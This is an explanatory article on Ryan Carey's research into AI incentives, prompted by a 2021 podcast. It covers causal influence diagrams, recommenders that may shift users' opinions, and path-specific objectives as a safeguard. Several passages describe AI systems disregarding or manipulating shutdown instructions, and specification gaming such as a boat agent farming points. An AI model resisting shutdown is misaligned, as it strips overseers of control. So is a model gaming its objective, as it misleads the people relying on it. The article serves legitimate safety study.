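# Ryan Carey on "What does your AI want?": the 2021 podcast episode and the analysis of AI incentives

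## What was the episode about, and what does it mean to ask what an AI wants?

"What does your AI want?" is episode 79 of the Towards Data Science Podcast, an interview series on data science and machine learning. It came out on 14 April 2021 and runs for 57 minutes. The host, Jeremie Harris, interviewed Ryan Carey, a former medical doctor who was then researching AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. They discussed the incentives of AI systems, meaning which actions help a system achieve the goal its programmers set, including actions the programmers never had in mind.

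Harris sometimes wrote companion articles with takeaways and timestamps, such as *The Inner Alignment Problem* (Harris, 2021), which accompanied an interview with the safety researcher Evan Hubinger two months after Carey's. No transcript or companion article for the Carey interview appears to be publicly available, so the published description is the best record of the episode's argument, and Carey's views have to come from Carey's own writing.

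### The argument in the published description

Programmers train a machine learning system by giving it a number to optimise, often a loss function, which is a measure of error that training drives down. In Towards Data Science's description of *What does your AI want?* (2021), written in the host's first person, Harris starts from the idea that programmers decide what the system wants when they choose this number. Harris then rejects that idea, arguing that a system can have incentives that are far from obvious in its initial programming.

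This is possible because an objective, the quantity that programmers have set a system to maximise, defines success without specifying how to achieve it. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) cites a well-known case from the racing game Coast Runners. The score was supposed to represent racing well, but an agent learned to maximise it by collecting the same power-ups over and over instead of completing the course.

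Harris's main example is Twitter's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts a user sees. Its nominal job is to predict which tweets a user is most likely to engage with. It can do this well by choosing tweets that suit the user. It can also nudge users towards simplistic and partisan views, which makes them easier to predict, so later recommendations succeed more often. Both methods raise engagement, so a company that looked only at its engagement figures could not tell which one its system had used.

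Harris writes that inconsistencies between AI systems' incentives and ours will matter more as the systems become more capable, and gives this as the reason for talking to Carey. Carey makes a similar but more cautious case in his thesis. He argues that a highly capable system with an open-ended task and an imperfect objective might have an incentive to disregard an instruction to shut down, or to stop anyone from giving it. Writing in 2024, he added that experts disagree substantially about how realistic this is, because the case relies on speculation about what future systems will be able to do.

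In the Twitter passage, Harris jumps from something a recommender could do to a claim about what AIs are already doing. Harris reports that "some have argued" that this is a key reason for social media's divisive effect on politics, then treats it as settled that the incentives of many current AIs already deviate from those of their programmers and are shaping society. But an incentive can exist without any system having acted on it, and a system can act on it without much effect on politics. Harris had also given a different explanation in the description of an earlier Towards Data Science episode, *Does AI have to be understandable to be ethical?*, which linked the polarization of Twitter and YouTube users to company cultures that optimise narrow metrics such as short-term engagement. On that explanation, managers are at fault for choosing a poor target, and the software need not reshape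 its users.

### Russell's version of the recommender worry

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the lead author of a widely used AI textbook, had already made the claim about predictable users in *Human Compatible* (October 2019). Russell considers a social media algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. He argues that the algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to present items that the user likes. A more predictable user clicks more reliably and brings in more revenue, and Russell says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Like any rational entity, the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*,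 describe this as an observer effect, in which a system that learns people's preferences often changes them.

Russell makes much stronger claims than Harris about the results, which in the book include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

In the month of the podcast, Freitas-Groff (2021) quoted Russell's passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* and asked whether anyone could support it. Freitas-Groff did not doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but was surprised by the claim that existing ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain from it might be indistinguishable from noise, or trivial compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Changing what people want is also different from telling them something new. A viewer who discovers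 a YouTube channel may well click on its later videos, so a recommender gains clicks by introducing the channel, even though the viewer's tastes may not have changed.

The best-known example of the time calls for similar caution. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), an article on Russell's ideas, described how YouTube's recommender, built to maximise viewing time, seemed to do so by recommending increasingly extreme videos. One researcher found that footage of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Russell's mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler one, in which the system recommends extreme videos because they already hold people's attention, without changing anybody's mind.

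Only data from real platforms can show whether recommenders shift their users' opinions. But given a few definitions, one can work out from the task itself whether a recommender has an incentive to do so.

### Objectives, policies and incentives

Carey introduces the terms with the example of a garden sprinkler. An agent decides whether to turn the sprinkler on, and its goal is healthy grass. Its utility, the numerical value of an outcome for the agent, is 1 if the grass is healthy and 0 if it is not. The probability that the grass is healthy is 0.9 with the sprinkler on and 0.1 with it off.

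A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it can observe. This agent observes nothing before it decides, so its two simplest policies are "on" and "off". The expected utility of a policy is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

- on: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- off: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

Tossing a fair coin to decide is also a policy, with an expected utility of 0.5. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility available, and here that policy is "on". If the agent had a rain gauge that read either wet or dry, it would have four simple policies: always on, never on, on only when dry, and on only when wet.

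Now suppose the owner judges the lawn with a camera that registers the colour green, and the sprinkler can spray green dye as well as water. Water produces a green lawn nine times in ten, while dye always does. Spraying dye therefore has an expected utility of 1 and becomes the optimal policy, even if the grass underneath dies. The agent now has an incentive to dye the lawn, although nobody programmed it to prefer dye. The incentive comes from what the camera measures, what the sprinkler can do and what each action causes, so removing the dye would remove the incentive.

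Carey's research addresses what an AI wants by studying its incentives. An incentive is a feature of the decision problem that makes it worthwhile for an agent pursuing the objective to respond to something or influence it. Carey defines incentives using the agent's utility and the causal relationships around it, without reference to feelings, desires or consciousness, so someone who thinks no machine could ever want anything can still accept that the sprinkler has an incentive to use dye. In a short profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, Carey describes the aim as finding out what a system might have an incentive to influence or respond to, in order to judge whether an optimal system would behave safely. Ideally, a recommender would have no incentive to influence a user's opinions, and a system would respond to a shutdown command.

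Carey points out that these concepts aren't specific to AI. They also apply to people, but less neatly, because programmers train AI systems on explicit objective functions, and such a function only loosely approximates human behavior.

The same arithmetic makes Russell's argument easier to examine. Take a recommender that shows a user one post a day and scores a point for each click. (The numbers are invented.) If it picks posts to suit the user's present tastes, the user clicks with probability 0.6. If it shows partisan posts instead, the user clicks with probability 0.3 on the first two days, then with probability 0.9 from the third day on, because the user's views have hardened. Over ten days, the first policy has an expected utility of 10 × 0.6 = 6 clicks. The second has 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.8 clicks, so the recommender scores more by changing the user's views. Over three days the first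 policy does better, with 1.8 clicks against 1.5, and over four days the two tie.

So the incentive depends on how far ahead the objective counts clicks, and *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to systems trained over long horizons. It depends just as much on the assumption, which Freitas-Groff doubted, that two days of posts can harden anyone's views. If they can't, the second policy yields 3 clicks in ten days and the incentive disappears.

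An analysis of this kind describes what the best available policy would do. A real system may never find that policy, or it may have learned to pursue something other than its objective. Harris's interview with Hubinger was about the second possibility. Hubinger gave the example of an AI trained to reach the centre of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the centre. The AI learns to look for green arrows, although its developers believe it has learned to solve mazes, and it fails when someone puts the arrow elsewhere. The incentives in the task favour reaching the centre whatever the AI has learned to pursue, so finding out what such a system "wants" in that second sense would require studying the system itself and how it behaves in new settings.

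### Carey's route to the subject

According to his curriculum vitae, Carey completed a medical degree at Monash University in Australia in 2012. After working as a doctor, he took a master's degree in bioinformatics and theoretical systems biology at Imperial College London. In 2016 and 2017 he held junior research posts at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and at the Future of Humanity Institute. He interned at OpenAI in 2018 and returned to the Future of Humanity Institute that November as a research fellow. He led its AI safety team from 2019.

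One of his early papers, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), examined a remedy that Russell and collaborators had proposed. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it from human behaviour. An article in Quanta Magazine gives the example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If it asks first, Harriet can block the booking whenever she would dislike it. If all values in that range are equally likely, asking raises the expected payoff from 10 to 18, so the robot has an incentive to let itself be overruled. Carey objected that this incentive is fragile, because a robot whose initial beliefs about human preferences are even slightly wrong may still ignore or manipulate an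 instruction to shut down.

Carey's interest in causal models grew out of problems like this one. In his University of Oxford profile, he lists obedience, the manipulation of users and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose) as long-standing concerns, and says he increasingly found causal models useful for describing them. In his thesis acknowledgements, he recalls discussing the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models in 2019 with Tom Everitt, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Later that year, he gave talks at DeepMind titled "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour".

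He began a doctorate at Oxford in 2020. Harris describes it as a PhD in machine learning, but Carey's CV and thesis give the subject as statistics. He and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, in late 2020 according to the Future of Humanity Institute and in 2021 according to Carey's CV. In his thesis, finished in June 2024, he discusses where causal models of incentives fail as models of AI safety. He is now a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

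By the time of the podcast, the working group had written its central paper, *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021), by Everitt, Carey, Eric Langlois, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg. It replaces case-by-case arithmetic with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects that mark the agent's decisions and utility. It also gives rules for identifying possible incentives from the graph's arrows alone.

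## How can a diagram show what an agent has reason to do?

The nodes of a causal influence diagram are variables, and an arrow from rain to grass means that rain directly affects the grass. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use three kinds of node:

- A decision node is a variable that the agent sets, such as whether the sprinkler is on.
- A utility node is a number that the agent tries to make as high as possible on average.
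- A structure node is any other variable in the problem, such as the health of the grass.

An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it decides. In the sprinkler problem the agent observes nothing first, so the diagram is a chain, sprinkler → grass → utility. Giving the agent a rain gauge would add an arrow from the gauge to the sprinkler.

Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s, mainly to help people make better decisions. In an ordinary influence diagram, only the arrows downstream of a decision have to represent causes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) requires every arrow to be causal and uses the diagrams to work out the incentives of AI systems.

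A diagram shows which variables affect which, but it contains no probabilities. A structural causal influence model adds them by giving each variable except the decision a function and a random factor. The function computes the variable's value from that factor and from the variables with arrows into it. The decision has no function until someone chooses a policy.

Keeping the random factors separate lets us ask what would have happened in the same case under a different decision. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off, but we can't work out from these probabilities whether a lawn that flourished with the sprinkler on would have flourished without it. Perhaps nine lawns in ten need the sprinkler and the tenth is healthy only without it, so none of the lawns that flourished would have done so with the sprinkler off. Or perhaps eight in ten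 need it, one is healthy regardless and one dies regardless, so one in nine of the lawns that flourished would have done so anyway. Both versions fit the probabilities, so we have to specify in the model which is true.

### What the agent has reason to take into account

The paper's example of observation is a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions, but does not want the model to treat students differently because of their gender or race. The model observes each student's gender and high school. In this invented population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender has no effect on grades. The arrows are:

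- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility.

A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. In his thesis, which includes a longer version of the paper, Carey gives the example of a player who wins 1 for guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the player's expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. The concept does not apply to variables the decision affects, because the agent cannot observe them before deciding.

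In 2019 Everitt and colleagues set out a procedure for finding the variables that could have value of information. To test a variable, mark the decision and everything else that the agent observes. Then start from a utility node that the decision can affect and trace the arrows backwards, without passing through a marked node. If the trail reaches the variable, observing it could help. (The full rules also let the trail turn and run forwards, which catches variables that share a cause with the utility. That makes no difference here.)

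The trail from accuracy runs back through grade and education to high school, so high school could have value of information. The trail never reaches gender, because gender's only arrow leads to the predicted grade, a marked node. When we test race, the trail stops at high school, which the model already observes. Once the model knows a student's high school, race adds no information about the grade.

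Race can still affect what the model predicts. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in that variable. The minimal reduction is the diagram left after deleting the arrow to the decision from each observation that could not have value of information. A response incentive is possible if the minimal reduction still contains a path from the variable to the decision.

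The deletion matters because an optimal agent may use an observation that has no value to it. If two predictions for a student were equally good, the model could choose between them by gender and still be optimal. But a model that ignored gender could also be optimal, so there is no incentive to respond to it. Deleting the arrow from gender leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade, so a response incentive on race is possible.

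| Variable | Observed? | Could have value of information? | Could have a response incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race | No | No | Yes |
| Education | No | Yes | No |

The results for education are the reverse of those for race. The model would predict better if it could observe the quality of a student's education, but it can only infer that quality from the school, so a change in education alone would not alter the prediction.

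Response incentives are directly connected to counterfactual fairness, a standard that the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A prediction meets the standard if it would have been the same had the student been of another race, even with the other changes that would have followed, such as attending a different school. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors proved that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. An earlier test by Kusner's group could only show whether unfairness was possible, which it is whenever the attribute has any path to the decision. Gender and race both have such a path, but the newer test shows that an optimal model can always be fair with respect to gender, while it might be unable to be fair with respect to race.

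The university could remove the incentive by hiding each student's high school from the model. The model would then lose its only useful observation, so its predictions would be less accurate if schools did predict grades.

Not everyone accepts counterfactual fairness as the right standard. Carey discusses admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women more often applied to departments with low admission rates. The researcher Silvia Chiappa has argued that the college was not being unfair. Someone who agrees would object only to some of the routes by which an attribute can affect a decision. A response incentive can also be desirable, such as an incentive to respond to a shutdown command.

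### What the agent has reason to influence

The paper's second example, an algorithm that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks, is close to Harris's Twitter case. The arrows are:

- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions

A variable has value of control if the agent could increase its expected utility by setting that variable. A player who could place the coin heads up would always guess correctly, so the coin's value of control is 0.5, the same as its value of information. The test for value of control is whether the minimal reduction contains a path from the variable to the utility. Both the original and the influenced opinions have such a path.

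But the recommender cannot change what users thought before they saw its posts. In 2019 Everitt and his co-authors treated value of control as a kind of incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that, on that view, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it couldn't make that happen. The same problem arises with the grade predictor. It would be more accurate if it could send every applicant to a school whose pupils all get the same grade, but its predictions don't affect where anyone went to school.

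They therefore defined a narrower concept, called an instrumental control incentive in the 2021 paper. It requires that the agent can influence the variable and thereby affect its own utility. A diagram shows this incentive when a path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Influenced opinions lie on such a path, unlike original opinions.

The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is a "what if" inside another "what if". Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Let W be the variable in question, and let W_d be the value W would have taken if the agent had chosen some other decision, d. Now keep the agent's actual decision but give W the value W_d, and call the resulting utility U(W_d). There is an instrumental control incentive on W if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation o that the agent could observe and some alternative d for which

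E[U(W_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where E[U | o] is the expected utility in that situation. In other words, the agent's expected utility changes if its decision loses its usual effect on W and keeps all its other effects.

An invented example shows how this works. A recommender chooses a week's feed for a politically neutral user, and the feed is either political or apolitical. A political feed makes the user partisan, while an apolitical feed leaves the user neutral. The probability that the user clicks on a post depends on both the feed and the user's opinion:

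| Feed | Neutral user | Partisan user |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Apolitical | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The political feed makes the user partisan and produces a click rate of 0.60. The apolitical feed leaves the user neutral and produces a click rate of 0.50, so the political feed is optimal. If the user saw the political feed but held the neutral opinion that the apolitical feed would have left, the click rate would be 0.40. Because this differs from 0.60, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

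The table also shows that the political feed would be the worse choice for a user who stayed neutral, with a click rate of 0.40 against 0.50 for the alternative. It is the better choice only because it makes the user partisan, which raises the click rate by 0.20.

In this example, opinion has no value of control, because the recommender already produces the opinion that earns it the most clicks. If the political feed converted only three users in four, its average click rate would be 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55. Setting opinions directly would then raise the rate by 0.05, to 0.60.

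### What the arrows can and cannot settle

The tests for all four concepts are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram could produce one. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule one out, at least one choice would.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for instrumental control incentives. If no path runs from the decision through W to the utility, then either the decision cannot affect W or W cannot affect the utility. Either way, replacing W with W_d doesn't change the utility, so there is no incentive. If there is a path, we can build a model that has the incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If W instead takes the value it would have had under decision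 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and the utility falls to 0.

Work published in 1998 and 2001 had already shown that the test for value of information was sound. Carey believes the 2021 paper gave the first correct proof that the test was also complete. Two other groups found the same result independently.

A missing path therefore rules an incentive out, while a path shows only that one is possible. Suppose we change one number in the click-rate table, so that a neutral user clicks on political posts with probability 0.60 instead of 0.40. The arrows stay the same, because the user's opinion still affects clicks on the apolitical feed. The political feed is still optimal, but it now earns 0.60 whatever the user thinks, so the instrumental control incentive is gone. We can't determine from the recommender's diagram whether Harris was right about Twitter, because the answer depends on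 numbers that the diagram omits. Carey adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the arrows allow it, and that the tests don't measure its strength.

The tests also depend on having the right arrows, and data on what an agent does may not be enough to find them. Carey shows this with two small models. In both, the decision D is 0 or 1, and another variable, W, equals D. In one model, the utility is U = W + D, so an arrow runs from W to U. In the other, U = 2D, so W has no arrow to U. Whatever policy the agent follows, the two models produce identical data: U is 0 when D and W are 0, and 2 when D and W are 1.

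The two models nevertheless imply different incentives. The optimal decision is 1 in both, with a utility of 2. If we keep that decision but set W to 0, the value W would have had under the other decision, the utility falls to 1 in the model with U = W + D and stays at 2 in the model with U = 2D. Only the first model, which has an arrow from W to U, has an instrumental control incentive on W. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, makes the general point that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

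The recommender in the click-rate table has the same problem. Its logs would contain partisan users clicking on political posts at a rate of 0.60 and neutral users clicking on apolitical posts at 0.50. The incentive depends on the 0.40 rate for neutral users shown political posts, which the logs would never contain because no user in the example stays neutral on a political feed. To find that rate, someone would have to change a user's opinion while keeping the feed the same, or make assumptions about what would happen.

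### Influence as a side effect

In the altered table, where political posts earn 0.60 from everyone, the recommender gains nothing from making users partisan. It still shows them the political feed, and they still become partisan. An instrumental control incentive does not cover this case, because the change in opinion is only a side effect of getting clicks.

Carey later introduced impact incentives to cover side effects as well as influence that serves the objective. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from the value it would have had under a baseline policy, such as always showing the apolitical feed. The political feed leaves the user partisan, while the baseline would have left the user neutral, so there is an impact incentive on opinion in both versions of the table.

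An impact incentive requires a path from the decision to the variable and a path from the decision to the utility. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, it doesn't require the path to the utility to go through the variable. If a feed affected how well users slept, and sleep had no effect on clicks, there could be an impact incentive on sleep but no instrumental control incentive.

A real recommender could change opinions in this way if, as Carey suggests, the most persuasive videos were also the ones users already preferred to click on. For example, YouTube's extreme videos might have changed viewers' minds even if the system recommended them only because they already held people's attention.

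So removing the instrumental control incentive on opinions, for instance by changing the recommender's objective, would not guarantee that opinions stay the same. Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies, which are variables that tend to change together. If angry users click more and anger tends to make people partisan, a recommender with an incentive to make users angry might choose much the same posts as one with an incentive to make them partisan.

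## Do recommender systems steer their users, and can they be built not to?

Harris's account of Twitter makes three claims without separating them: that a recommender has an incentive to make its users more partisan, that real recommenders act on this incentive, and that the result has divided politics. A model can support the first claim, but the other two need evidence from real feeds.

### The time horizon

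In the invented ten-day example, changing the user's views reduced clicks at first and increased them only later, so a recommender scored only on the next click would have no incentive to change them. Scoring over a longer period is realistic. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward over time. YouTube and Meta were among the companies leading this work.

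Scoring each click separately does not always stop a recommender system from optimizing for future clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous choice. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should always defect, and under ordinary training the agents almost always did.

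The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that had been cooperating benefited from its own earlier choice during the scoring round, so it scored well and the procedure copied it. The reward had not changed, but the selection step made delayed benefits count. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

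They found a similar effect in a toy news recommender. Simulated users arrived one at a time, the system chose an article for the top position, and the user clicked according to their interests. Seeing a topic always made users more interested in it. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training and changed users' interests faster and by more. At equal accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when accuracy was lower. This suggests that only fairly competent recommenders could exploit the effect.

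Two years later, Carroll and colleagues compared short and long horizons directly. They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle and made users easier to predict in two regions of it by making their choices there less random. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. A third also had a long horizon, but its objective rewarded items that would have suited the user's original tastes, or those they would have developed from random recommendations. The table gives the average total engagement, first as it occurred and then as it would have been under each of these two alternative sets of tastes.

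| Recommender | Tastes the user ended up with | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that would have had no value to users with their original tastes. The added terms prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Users' tastes also shifted under the short-horizon recommender, though less, even though it had no incentive to change them.

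Both simulations support the claim about incentives only if users can be changed in the ways the researchers assumed. Krueger and colleagues built the drift in users' interests into their model. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and noted that not every real setting has this property. Neither result resolves Freitas-Groff's objection that making real people more predictable may be too hard to be worthwhile for a recommender.

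### What researchers have found on real feeds

The newest audit of X, formerly Twitter, measures which posts the algorithm amplifies. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected posts from the feeds of 715 American users. They compared each user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user has chosen, with the "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects. They used an AI model to classify the personal values each post expressed, and surveyed the users about their own values.

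People mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but X's algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values. In *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, Petrova (2026) reports that the researchers propose replies as the explanation. Users liked and reposted things they agreed with, but their replies matched their values less closely, as one would expect if they were often arguing. The algorithm gives replies a lot of weight, so arguing with a post may bring more posts like it.

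This loop can run without anyone changing their mind. A user who had always disliked a certain kind of post and argued with it would get more of it. The audit therefore supports Harris's other explanation, that companies choose poor targets, better than it supports the idea that recommenders reshape their users.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that did measure attitudes. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points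 less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. This could help explain why an earlier study found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election.

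So X's algorithm changed opinions and raised engagement. Harris's claim also requires that the changed opinions caused some of the extra engagement, rather than just being a side effect of it. The results also fit poorly with his description of users becoming more partisan, since neither partisanship nor affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one) changed significantly.

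*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the missing link. The researchers used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in the summer of 2024. In one experiment they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed, and in another they inserted more of them. Seeing fewer of these posts raised participants' ratings of their warmth towards the other party by 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 points.

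Neither experiment had a statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. If colder feelings towards the other party made people engage much more, one might expect the group that saw more hostile posts to have done so. But a week is short, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might detect a small difference.

A longer experiment also found small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election, assigning 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives favoured material such as constructive posts, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, they narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. People spent slightly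 less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence.

These experiments measured attitudes and engagement, but not whether users became easier to predict, which is the change Russell and Harris describe. There is therefore good evidence that ranking can shift political attitudes somewhat, but much weaker evidence that recommenders benefit from the shift.

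The claim that recommenders have divided politics is even harder to judge, because users affect one another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can therefore miss effects that spread through the whole platform. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because the people who write posts would adapt. So the experiments may understate what algorithms do, but that doesn't show that algorithms are a main cause of political division.

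### Rewarding predicted clicks

Designers can remove the incentive without first settling that question. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Engineers would train a separate model of what the user likes and use it to predict clicks from the user's original opinions. The posts could still change the user's opinions, but no path would run from the changed opinions to the utility, so there could be no instrumental control incentive on them.

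Under the original objective in the click-rate table, the political feed won by 0.60 to 0.50, because it made a neutral user partisan. The new objective scores both feeds by how a neutral user would respond:

- political feed: 0.40
- apolitical feed: 0.50

The recommender now gets no reward for making the user partisan, so it chooses the apolitical feed and the user stays neutral. The company's real click rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50, a loss of a sixth of its clicks. For a user who was partisan from the start, the same objective scores the political feed at 0.60 and the apolitical one at 0.45, so that user still gets political posts.

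This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked. Suppose engineers train it on ordinary logs, in which everyone who saw a political feed had already become partisan. The model would learn that political feeds earn 0.60 and apolitical ones 0.50, and the recommender would go back to choosing the political feed. Everitt and colleagues call this "baking in" the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it by itself.

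A model of people's original tastes gradually becomes wrong, because their interests also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. But if engineers refresh the model every month using people's current opinions, posts shown this month can affect next month's predictions. A recommender whose objective covers both months could then again increase its reward by changing people's opinions.

### Path-specific objectives

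Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They first identify what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a good reward for and that deliberate action could easily harm. A user's political beliefs might qualify. Hardly anyone would trust a company to specify which beliefs its recommender should encourage, so the method aims to give the recommender no incentive to influence a user's beliefs.

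To score a possible action, the designer:

1. chooses a default action, such as recommending something at random;
2. estimates what the delicate state would have been after the default action;
3. calculates the reward for the action under consideration, with the delicate state fixed at that estimate and everything else responding as usual.

If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate state, the score is the expected value of U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the value Z would have taken under ā. Because Z_ā does not depend on a, the agent cannot raise its score by changing Z. Rewarding clicks predicted from a frozen model of the user's preferences is a special case in which Z stays at its starting value.

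The choice of default can decide which feed the recommender shows. In the click-rate table, an apolitical default leaves the user neutral. The apolitical feed then scores 0.50 against 0.40 for the political feed, so the recommender shows the apolitical one. With a political default, Z_ā is the opinion of a partisan user. The political feed then scores 0.60 against 0.45, so the recommender shows it and the user becomes partisan. The recommender has no incentive to influence opinion in either case. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend taking the default from a policy the designer already trusts.

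They illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state and fixed at "on the path", the short route appears blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent uses the short route, because the method removes its incentive to push the person in without giving it an incentive to keep them out.

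Farquhar and colleagues ran a test closer to real recommenders, reusing the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they reasoned that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by being useful. They tried three ways of estimating what users' interests would otherwise have been: keeping them at their starting values, assuming a simple rule for how they change, and simulating random recommendations.

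Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The version that simulated random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as it did under ordinary training, as the researchers had intended, and training took less than 15% longer.

Users' interests still drifted. The simulation makes people more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them more, because it kept showing people the topics they already liked. The method removes the reward for changing users, so it protects them only if a recommender that isn't rewarded for changing them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since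 people already encounter influences from many directions, but say stability is hard to prove.

In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks of X's algorithm shifted people's views on current events. If that shift was a side effect of showing engaging posts, a path-specific objective might have left much of it in place. To limit the shift itself, a designer would have to change the ranking directly, as Stray and colleagues did, or penalise changes in users, as Carroll and colleagues did in simulation. But a penalty can also count against a recommender that changes someone's mind by showing them a good argument.

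## How well does the method fit the AI systems being built now?

### An AI that might resist shutdown

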